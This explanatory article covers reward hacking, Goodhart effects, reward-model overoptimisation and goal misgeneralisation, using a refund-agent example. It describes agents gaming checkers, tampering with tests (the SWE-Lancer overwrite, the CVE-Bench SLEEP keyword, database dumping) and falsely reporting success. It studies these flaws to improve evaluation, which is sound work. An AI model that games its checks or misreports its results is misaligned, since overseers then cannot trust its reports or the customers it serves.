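# Completion signals and true objectives: how an agent's reported success can separate from what it was meant to measure

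## Completion signals, objectives and capabilities

A completion signal is any observable record that people or programs take as evidence that a task is complete, such as a passed test, a score, a database entry, or a statement from whoever did the work. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers rely on these signals because much of their work now concerns agents, which are systems that use software tools to work through a task over many steps, and nobody can watch every step. Developers use the signals to decide whether an agent works, rank it against others, and train it. A signal can be wrong about whether the task is complete, and even an accurate one can mislead developers about the agent. Training on the signal adds another problem, because the agent gets the same reward whether or not it actually did the work.

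### One refund

A customer asks an online shop for a refund on a $40 kettle that arrived broken. The shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent is a large language model (a neural network trained on a large amount of text) with tools for looking up orders, checking a customer's identity and sending payments. The true objective is the state of the world the shop wants, in which this customer has her $40 and nobody else's account has changed. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action, given what it has seen so far. In agents of this kind, the policy is usually a neural network, and it is separate from the shop's refund policy. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every message, tool call and result.

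At the end the agent writes to the customer, "Your refund is on its way." That sentence is a self-report, the agent's own statement about whether it completed the task, and a busy shop might look at nothing else. A more careful shop adds a checker, meaning a program, person or model that turns an outcome into a completion signal. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes almost the same task. One checker is a program that looks in the shop's records for a ticket marked "resolved" and a refund marked "processed". Another searches the trajectory for an identity check, a payment of at most 100 and a confirmation message. A second language model grades the conversation for empathy, clarity and whether the agent based its answers on the refund rules it looked up. The attempt must also finish within ten turns.

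If the developers then train the agent, they combine some of these results into a number called the proxy reward. Reinforcement learning, the usual method, adjusts the policy to make actions that led to a high number more likely. The number is a proxy because it stands in for the true objective, which nobody can use directly in training.

### From signal to outcome, and from outcome to capability

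Someone who sees a positive signal usually wants to conclude both that this customer got her refund and that the agent can issue refunds, so the shop can safely leave the next thousand to it. The second conclusion is about capability, which is the ability to achieve a kind of objective reliably, including in new cases.

These are separate inferences, and they need separate evidence. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give them names. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing systems.) *Outcome validity* holds when a positive result from the checker is equivalent to success at the task. *Task validity* holds when success at the task is equivalent to having the capability that the benchmark is meant to measure. A sound evaluation needs the whole chain:

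capability ⇔ task success ⇔ positive signal

Suppose the agent has issued hundreds of refunds correctly, but today the payment service returns an error and the agent still writes "Your refund is on its way." No money has moved, so it would be wrong to conclude from the message that the refund was issued, even though the agent is as able to issue refunds as it was yesterday.

Suppose the correct refund in a test depends on a discount, a return fee and a missing item, and the developers have left the worked answer in a file the agent can open. The agent copies the answer, $31.20, and pays it. The completion signal is positive and the outcome is correct, but this doesn't show that the agent is capable of calculating refunds, which it will need to do for real customers when there is no answer file.

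Something similar happened in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated airline and shop customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the checker counts the attempt as a success if the database ends up unchanged. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent that returns nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable OpenAI model of the time. The do-nothing agent cannot look up a booking or interpret a fare rule. Arguably, the airline also wanted someone to explain the refusal to the customer, in which case the outcome was missing too and the break came one step earlier. Where the break falls therefore depends on how fully the true objective was written down, and Zhu and colleagues' audit lists the flaw under both kinds of validity.

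Because both links in the chain are equivalences, they can also fail by making an agent look less capable than it is, as when a capable agent fails a task that no agent could pass. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) requires that an agent be able to reach the reference answer, the final state against which the checker compares the agent's result, from the starting point and the customer's instructions. It notes that an earlier review found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, since repaired in τ-bench Verified. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable model.

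An agent can also succeed by chance, even with an accurate checker and no answer file. An agent that succeeds on 75% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³), but on all three only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Anthropic calls the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts *pass@k*, and the probability that all *k* succeed *pass^k*. A shop's customers each get one attempt, so a single correct refund is weak evidence of the capability the shop cares about.

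### Signal against outcome

If we ignore capability, every attempt falls into one of four cells. The counts come from an invented example in which the shop checked 100 refund attempts by hand against the bank's records.

| | True objective achieved | True objective not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive signal** | Confirmed success: 62 | False success: 18 |
| **No positive signal** | Unreported success: 3 | Honest failure: 17 |

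A *false success* is the "on its way" message after the payment error. An *honest failure* is the same error followed by a message admitting that the refund did not go through. *Unreported success* sounds odd, but it occurs whenever a checker is too narrow to recognise good work. Anthropic describes a case in which its model Opus 4.5, on a flight-booking task from the successor to τ-bench, found a loophole in the airline's rules. The checker marked the attempt as a failure, while Anthropic judged that the customer had come out better off than under the expected answer. (The airline might have put that attempt in a different cell.)

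The reported success rate in the table is (62 + 18) / 100, or 80%. The true success rate is (62 + 3) / 100, or 65%. Of the 35 attempts that failed, the agent or its checker presented 18 as successes, which is 51%. Those 18 also make up 22.5% of the 80 positive signals. The 22.5% is the relevant figure for a customer who has just read "Your refund is on its way", while the 51% is relevant to an engineer who wants to know what happens when the payment service goes down. A "rate of false success" could refer to either figure, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the denominator.

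The 15-point gap between the reported and true rates also understates how often the signal was wrong, because the 3 unreported successes offset 3 of the 18 false ones. With 18 of each, the two rates would be equal even though 36 signals in 100 were wrong. The reported rate can also rise without any more refunds being issued. If all 17 correctly reported failures became false successes, the reported rate would rise from 80% to 97% while the true rate stayed at 65%. A training procedure that counted only positive signals would record this as a large improvement.

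### What each kind of signal observes

Filling in that table required evidence beyond the signal, in this case the bank's records. How much extra evidence is needed depends on what the signal directly measures, which is often less than its label suggests.

An agent's report of success is direct evidence only that the agent produced that report. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

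A programmatic test checks only what its author wrote it to read. For software, that is usually the program's output on a few chosen inputs, so a faulty repair can pass if none of those inputs triggers the fault. For tasks like the refund, it is more often a final state. Zhu and colleagues say the checker should accept every state that a successful agent could leave behind. They say it should also check records the agent was not supposed to change, because otherwise an agent that refunds every customer will pass. They also want the required state to be complex enough that a trivial or random change will not produce it. Tests that search for a piece of text are even less strict. In τ-bench, an agent could pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks by dumping the entire database into its reply, because the reply would then contain the expected string.

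Anthropic's refund task also checks that the agent called the payment tool. This is evidence that the agent issued a command, but not that the command had any effect. People confused the two long before AI agents existed. In 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open when it should have closed. According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed, and the staff did not know that cooling water was pouring out through it as steam. The valve's indicator lamp followed the electrical command rather than the valve's position, so it indicated a closed valve once the command to close had been sent.

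CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, had a checker with a similar design. One of its attacks uses the command SLEEP to make a database pause, then times the delay. The checker looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

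Checking the refund's status in the shop's records is better than counting tool calls, but in a live shop the records may show a refund that never reached the customer, for example because their card had expired. A simulation has no bank beyond the database, so Anthropic can reasonably define the outcome as the final state of the environment. Once the agent is deployed, the same database entry is only a signal that the customer received the money.

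Human and model judges see only what they are shown. A judge who reads a polite, clear message in the conversation saying that the refund is on its way is mostly reading the agent's self-report. Judges can grade tasks that no simple program can, such as a research summary, and Anthropic treats expert human judgement as the standard for calibrating model judges. But people are slow and expensive, and model judges can make surprising mistakes. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the model judge accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks whose reference answer was "N/A".

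A reward is calculated from other signals, so it misses whatever they miss. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort the rewards for language models by source: a model fitted to human preferences, the verdicts of an AI judge, or a program that checks answers. All three reduce a complex set of goals to a single score, so different behaviours can get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may both earn full marks, as may a refund that the agent worked out and one that it copied.

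### When the signal becomes a target

At Three Mile Island, a part failed and the lamp did not register it, but nobody was trying to make the lamp give the right reading. A different problem arises when people or training procedures optimize for the signal itself. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy. In the original wording, which Goodhart (2006) repeats, a pattern that has held in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*.

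In the shop, the status "resolved" may track real refunds very well while clerks set it as an afterthought. Once a bonus or proxy reward depends on that status, there is a reason to close the ticket even if no refund has been made. Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in language model training, where high reward goes with real quality at first, but strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs that the evaluator scores inaccurately. Goodhart's law is a saying that doesn't specify when this happens or how fast, though researchers have since proved narrower results about proxies.

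Three failures need separate names because readers easily confuse them, especially since Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and closely related terms for reward hacking.

- *Reward hacking* is obtaining high proxy reward in a way that does not achieve the true objective, as when an agent that earns reward for resolved tickets closes them without paying anyone.
- *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training, as when every training complaint concerned the customer's latest order and the agent now smoothly refunds the latest order to someone who complained about an older one.
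- *False reporting* is a self-report that claims a success the agent did not achieve, whatever the reason for the claim and whether or not any reward depends on it.

The reward in the second case was accurate throughout training, so repairing it would not have helped. In the third case, the agent may have misread an error message, and the term does not imply intent to deceive.

In *measurement tampering*, a form of reward hacking, an agent manipulates the checker's evidence so that the measurements look good without producing the outcome they are meant to measure. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, was vulnerable to this. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could overwrite the contents without the password, substitute a test that always passes, and score 100% without completing any jobs.

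The payment service is usually up, and issuing the refund is then the natural way both to satisfy the customer and to earn the "resolved" status, so an agent that pursues either one will behave the same. An outage is a *distinguishing case*, a situation in which pursuing the signal and pursuing the true objective call for different actions. An agent pursuing the signal would close the ticket, even though leaving it open with an honest note would serve the customer better.

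Evaluators can construct such cases on purpose with a *held-out test*, which checks the same requirement as the visible test in a form that the agent could not see or train on. An agent that only learned to satisfy the visible test will probably fail the held-out one. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) asks agents to improve on published machine-learning results in the sciences. The working agent cannot access the test data, and a separate agent computes the score using a standard evaluator and none of the working agent's code. Another agent then reads each trajectory for signs of gaming. The designers first ran pilots in which agents worked on the raw code of published projects, and these exposed the shortcuts that the protocol now blocks.

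## What optimising an imperfect signal does to the objective

Optimising a signal means searching for whatever scores highest on it. Developers might generate many attempts and keep the one with the best score, or train a neural network to score higher. Some candidates score well because they are good and others because the signal overrates them, and the search favours both. How much true value results depends on how the signal's errors are distributed and how strongly the developers optimise.

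### The best of a thousand candidates

Suppose the shop's developers have 1,000 variants of the refund agent. Each variant has a true value V, and the checker gives it a proxy score U = V + X, where X is error. V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developers see only U and keep the variant with the highest score.

The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. U has a standard deviation of √2, because it is the sum of two such variables, so the winning proxy score is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. V and X contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the winner's score is true value and half is luck. Its expected true value is about 2.3. When both means are zero, the general rule for normal variables is

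expected true value = proxy score × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the errors had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the winning score would be about 10.2 and the expected true value only 1.0.

Developers who treated the 4.6 as the variant's true value would overestimate it, but the selection still helped them, since a variant picked at random has an expected value of 0. A larger search would help more. With a million variants, the winning score is about 6.9 and the true value about 3.4. As long as the errors are normal and independent of true value, optimising harder never lowers the winner's expected true value.

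That result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A checker's errors could be heavy-tailed if, say, a crash were occasionally recorded as an enormous score. Suppose the errors follow Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal curve with much fatter tails. The winning score among 1,000 variants is now usually above 20, but the winner's expected true value is roughly 0.1. This is because the winner is nearly always the variant with the largest error, and the size of that error is almost unrelated to the variant's true value.

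Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider all candidates whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and prove what happens to their expected true value as the threshold rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value falls back to the average for all candidates. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound. They also prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, so penalising distance from that model, a common remedy, does not rule out the problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's,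 a higher score among the top scorers even goes with a lower true value.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, which are networks trained to predict how much people would like a piece of text. They scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts, and the scores mostly looked normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for texts with extremely high scores but found no rewards large enough to cause the catastrophe. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors were also light-tailed.

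Even when errors have light tails, stricter selection can stop raising true value if the errors depend on it. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the checker scores candidates perfectly unless they are mediocre, with V between −1 and 1. Mediocre candidates' scores contain a normal error with variance 4. The errors average zero at every level of V, but very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre candidates, so stricter selection can't push the expected true value much past 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the mediocre candidates closest to 1 are the most likely to cross a high threshold.) Real checkers may well behave like this, since half-finished work is often the hardest to grade.

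### Four mechanisms

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published a taxonomy of Goodhart effects with four categories. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise it. The refund agent could run into all four.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the selection effect above. The shop tries forty versions of its agent on the same hundred refunds and deploys the top scorer. Part of that version's lead was luck, so it does worse on the next hundred.

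*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. Suppose that among ordinary agents, those that close more tickets per hour also refund more customers, because competent agents do both. Training then produces an agent that closes 2,000 tickets an hour. It can only work that fast by closing tickets without opening the complaints, so its higher closure rate no longer means more refunds.

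In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. For example, customers who get a refund usually also get a confirmation email, because the payment triggers it. An agent trained to produce confirmation emails can send them itself, but doing so doesn't trigger a payment.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone or something games the proxy. For example, an agent with write access to the shop's records might mark its own refunds as "processed".

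The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. More test refunds would average out the luck in the first case, but extra emails would not cause payments, however many were sent. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows roughly how noisy a score is can discount it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because it does not show up in data from ordinary agents.

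### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

A developer might hope to find a proxy that leaves things out but does no harm, meaning that it never goes up while the true reward goes down. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this precise. For a given reward function, let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average, with later rewards discounted. Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

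J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward J₁ and a true reward J₂ are *unhackable* if no switch from one policy π to another policy π′ improves J₁ while making J₂ worse. Some proxies meet this condition for uninteresting reasons. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy the same value, and an *equivalent* proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. A developer would like an unhackable proxy that distinguishes between some policies without having to match the true ranking exactly.

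Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change of rooms raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. A robot that cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, while one that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, gets an average of 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

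Their main theorem generalises this to any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent. An open set is roughly one where slightly changing any policy's action probabilities, in any direction, gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies contains an open set. So does the set of policies that come within some fixed margin of the best possible reward, so the theorem still applies when only near-optimal policies are considered.

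The proof relies on J being linear in a policy's visit counts, which measure how often the policy takes each action in each state, again discounting later steps. J is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards. A reward function is therefore an arrow in the space of visit counts, and a policy's value is how far along the arrow it lies. Skalse and colleagues show that an open set of policies corresponds to an open set of visit counts, so small steps are possible in every direction. If the arrows for the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, some small step raises the value under one and lowers it under the other, which is a case of hacking. Hacking is impossible only if both arrows point the same way, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

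A finite set of policies may not contain one where that step would land. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. They find one by gradually rotating the true reward's arrow until some pair of policies is tied, just before their ranking would reverse. This proxy is unhackable because it only turns strict preferences into ties. The result applies to the robot with its eight possible sets of rooms, and to the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment.

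The theorem does not show how much harm a bad proxy does. Ranking one pair of policies in the wrong order is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if their true rewards differ by only a millionth. The theorem also does not show that training will ever move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict and note that it covers harmless cases. An agent that solved climate change while learning to wash dishes would score badly on a dishwashing proxy and very well on the true reward. The possibility of such a policy is enough to make the proxy hackable, though no training run will find it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if optimising it fully leaves the true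 reward lower than under a chosen reference policy.

It is also unclear how directly the theorem applies to a large neural network. A network can represent only some of the policies possible in a rich environment, and that subset might have no volume. For infinite sets without volume, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows a non-trivial unhackable proxy and one that doesn't.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

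Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same visit counts to explain what happens during training. The visit counts that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, with deterministic policies at its corners. Training on a proxy moves the policy through this solid, roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward also rises at first. When the policy hits a face, it can't go any further in the proxy's direction, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

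The same thing happens in an invented two-dimensional example, where an agent has three hours to spend on checking that payments arrived and closing tickets. An hour of checking is worth 1 to the shop and an hour of closing is worth nothing, but the proxy scores checking at 1 per hour and closing at 2. Training starts from an agent that does neither and adds two hours of closing for every hour of checking, because the proxy score rises fastest in that direction.

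| | Hours checking | Hours closing | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time runs out | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| End of training | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

While the agent has spare time, both rewards go up. Once it has used all three hours, it can raise the proxy reward only by taking time from checking and spending it on closing. As the proxy reward rises by its last 1 point, the shop loses everything it had gained.

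Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated environments, such as grids and decision trees, with up to a few hundred states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward, and trained policies under increasing optimisation pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They call this pervasive, though there was no such drop in about four experiments out of five. The figure also depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real agents. The geometry does explain why a drop was less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small, and more likely under stronger optimisation.

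They also derive a rule for when to stop. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The developers should stop at the first step where

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

In the example, the true angle is about 63° and the proxy's arrow has length √5, so the right-hand side is 2.0. On the first stretch, the proxy gains about 2.24 per unit of distance, so training continues. Along the time limit, the proxy gains only 0.71, so training stops with the true reward at its peak.

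The rule is pessimistic because it guards against every true reward within the angle θ. A different shop might care only about closed tickets, which puts its true reward just 27° from the proxy. The rule would stop its training early too, even though the last stretch would have raised its true reward from 2 to 3. In the experiments in the preprint *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), stopping early prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the developers guess θ too low, the result can be as bad as without the rule. They can estimate θ if they can evaluate the true reward directly by some expensive method, such as expert judgement, but the proxy was meant to replace that evaluation.

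### Measurements on language models

Nobody can compute a language model's visit counts exactly, so researchers have measured the curve instead. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Those models are now several generations old and the fitted numbers are out of date, but later studies have kept the experimental design.

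Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting human judgements for every point on a curve would cost too much. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of the labels. They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, a policy generated *n* responses and they kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the policy on the proxy score.

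They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new policy gives every response the same probability as the original one, and grows as the two separate. For best-of-n it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which comes to 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10.0 for 60,000. (All logarithms here are natural.) If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score R follows

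best-of-n: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The original policy has R = 0. The coefficient α describes the initial gain from optimisation, and β describes how quickly that gain wears off. Gao and colleagues fitted both coefficients to the data separately for each method. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

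The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero. This happens at *d* = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β), and the score is back to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses, with a score of 1.25. The score then falls so slowly with *n* that losing the whole gain would take around 200 billion responses. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

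Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they held up better under optimisation, and more training data also helped. Proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Surprisingly, a larger policy (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise any faster.

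Gao and colleagues think α partly reflects regressional Goodhart, and they attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart, as the policy's responses drift away from the ones the proxy was trained on. They don't think their models were capable of adversarial Goodhart, and they warn that the formulas may not hold for models that are. Independent, light-tailed errors can't make the true reward fall, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore suggest that the errors in Gao and colleagues' proxies depended on true value, so that the responses the proxy overrated most were also bad ones.

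The main limitation is that the gold model stands in for people, so the experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

Later studies support parts of this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgement of the responses as the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well there too, but a simple quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support the rise and fall in true reward more strongly than they support either equation.

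Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the closest recent replication in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000, chose the best of up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest gold score along each curve. That peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), with an R² (the share of variation that the fit explains) of 0.970 to 0.992. When they added realistic noise that changed a third of the labels, R² was 0.947 to 0.963.

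This growth is very slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), using 500 times as much data, the full range of the experiment, would raise it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain, assuming that the true rewards are independent and normally distributed. The limit depends on the smaller of the KL divergence and roughly log M, so once the KL divergence passes log M, further optimisation can't raise it. For the smallest proxy, though, log M fits about as well as √(log M), and the tests clearly separate the two only for the larger proxies. The study approximates the result of reinforcement learning by reweighting responses that the original model had already written, and doesn't train any policies. It therefore confirms that the data behind a proxy limit what optimisation can achieve, but leaves Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning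 curve untested on modern models.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) make the stronger claim that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium that no alignment method can remove, and that it gets worse without bound as agents acquire more tools. They start from a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which an employer pays a worker who divides effort between several tasks. If some tasks are easier to measure, basing pay on the measurements leads the worker to put more effort into those tasks and less into the rest.

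Wang and Huang assume that the quality of work has N ≥ 2 dimensions, that the evaluation reduces these to K < N, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its total effort is limited. They also assume that each dimension has its own effort with diminishing returns, and that the agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the dimensions. If the designer gives dimension *i* a weight *w* and the evaluation rewards it with a weight *r*, the agent's own weight is

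λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* for evaluated dimensions, and (1 − λ)*w* for the others

where λ, strictly between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour rather than the designer's real goals. They conclude that the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation leaves out, and that the result is worse than the best possible allocation.

Suppose the shop values prompt replies and checked payments equally, but evaluates only prompt replies. Let all the weights *w* and *r* be 1, let the quality of each task be the square root of the effort spent on it, and let λ be 0.5. The ideal agent splits its effort evenly. The trained agent spends 80% of its effort on replies and 20% on checking, and the shop loses about 5% of the possible value. If λ is 0.9, the agent spends 1% of its effort on checking, and the loss is about 23%.

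Under these assumptions, some distortion is inevitable. But a 5% shortfall from an ideal is much milder than what most people mean by reward hacking, and the customer may still get her refund. The theorem compares the agent with a perfect allocation of effort, so it doesn't show that training makes the agent worse or that true value falls as optimisation continues.

The theorem depends on more than the assumption that K is smaller than N. Wang and Huang say no alignment researcher could deny that assumption, because no finite evaluation captures every aspect of quality. But a single score that exactly equals the shop's true value also satisfies it, since the score reduces N dimensions to one, and an agent that maximises this score allocates its effort perfectly. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities. That's true,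 but if it is the direction of the shop's true value, no other direction is needed. The proof relies on the formula for the agent's weights, in which the evaluation gives some dimensions no credit at all. The theorem therefore assumes a particular kind of imperfect proxy. That is realistic, since nobody has the perfect score, but it doesn't follow from evaluation being finite.

The conclusion weakens or disappears without the other assumptions. If the agent fully shares the designer's goals, λ is zero and there is no distortion. If effort were unlimited, the agent wouldn't have to neglect anything. If the same work produces both measured and unmeasured quality, as when the agent must check a payment to write an accurate reply, rewarding one also rewards the other. Wang and Huang accept that this overlap reduces the distortion, and they list complete evaluation, which may be possible in formal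 verification, as an exception.

The claim about tools also requires that every pair of tools can interact and that a fixed fraction of the pairs adds a new dimension of quality. The number of dimensions then grows with the square of the number of tools, so if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the fraction of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. It doesn't follow that the harm grows without bound. In the shop example with λ = 0.5 and one evaluated dimension, increasing the total number of equally valuable dimensions from 2 to 100 reduces coverage from 50% to 1%, but the loss also drops, from about 5% of the ideal value to about 0.5%. This is because a single favoured dimension can divert only a limited amount of effort from the other 99, and the agent still weighs those 99 correctly against each other.

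Wang and Huang propose testing the tool claim by giving toolsets of different sizes to one model and measuring quality on dimensions the evaluation omits, but they report no experiments. Any such test would also have to estimate λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. The size of the distortion in the refund example depended heavily on λ, but the model takes λ as given and does not explain what goal a policy learns in training.

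## Why a trained policy may not separate the signal from the objective

Suppose the shop trains its refund agent on 10,000 refunds, and the payment service works every time. The goal of paying customers and the goal of resolving tickets then lead to the same actions and the same reward in every case. The training data fit both goals equally well. This is called *underdetermination*, which means that more than one explanation fits everything observed. Another 10,000 refunds of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would fit both goals too.

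"Goal" here is shorthand for what the agent would do in other situations, and the network need not represent it explicitly. The two goals lead to different behavior only in some cases, such as an outage. What a trained network does in those cases depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others. This bias usually favors solutions that are simpler or easier to learn.

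### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this situation in video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

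The trained agent didn't ignore the coin entirely. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin that it could hit only by accident, and the trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that.

"Go right" and "go to the wall" also coincided in training, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to see which the agent had learned. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. The training method, PPO, also trains a *critic*, which predicts future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. A single training run with an accurate reward therefore produced a policy that headed right and a critic that valued the wall.

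In a maze game, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. A developer who had lines in mind would call this a mistake, but there was no way to tell from the training data whether colour or shape mattered.

A keys-and-chests game used by Langosco and colleagues shows that an agent can learn to pursue a proxy even when it doesn't perfectly match the training reward. The agent collects keys in a maze and spends one key on each chest it opens, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. With 10 keys and 5 chests, for example, the sixth key is useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally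 it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the top right corner of the screen, which were only a display of its inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this goal because it comes across keys more often than it opens chests.

The reward was accurate in all three games, so these are cases of goal misgeneralisation, not reward hacking.

### One level in a thousand

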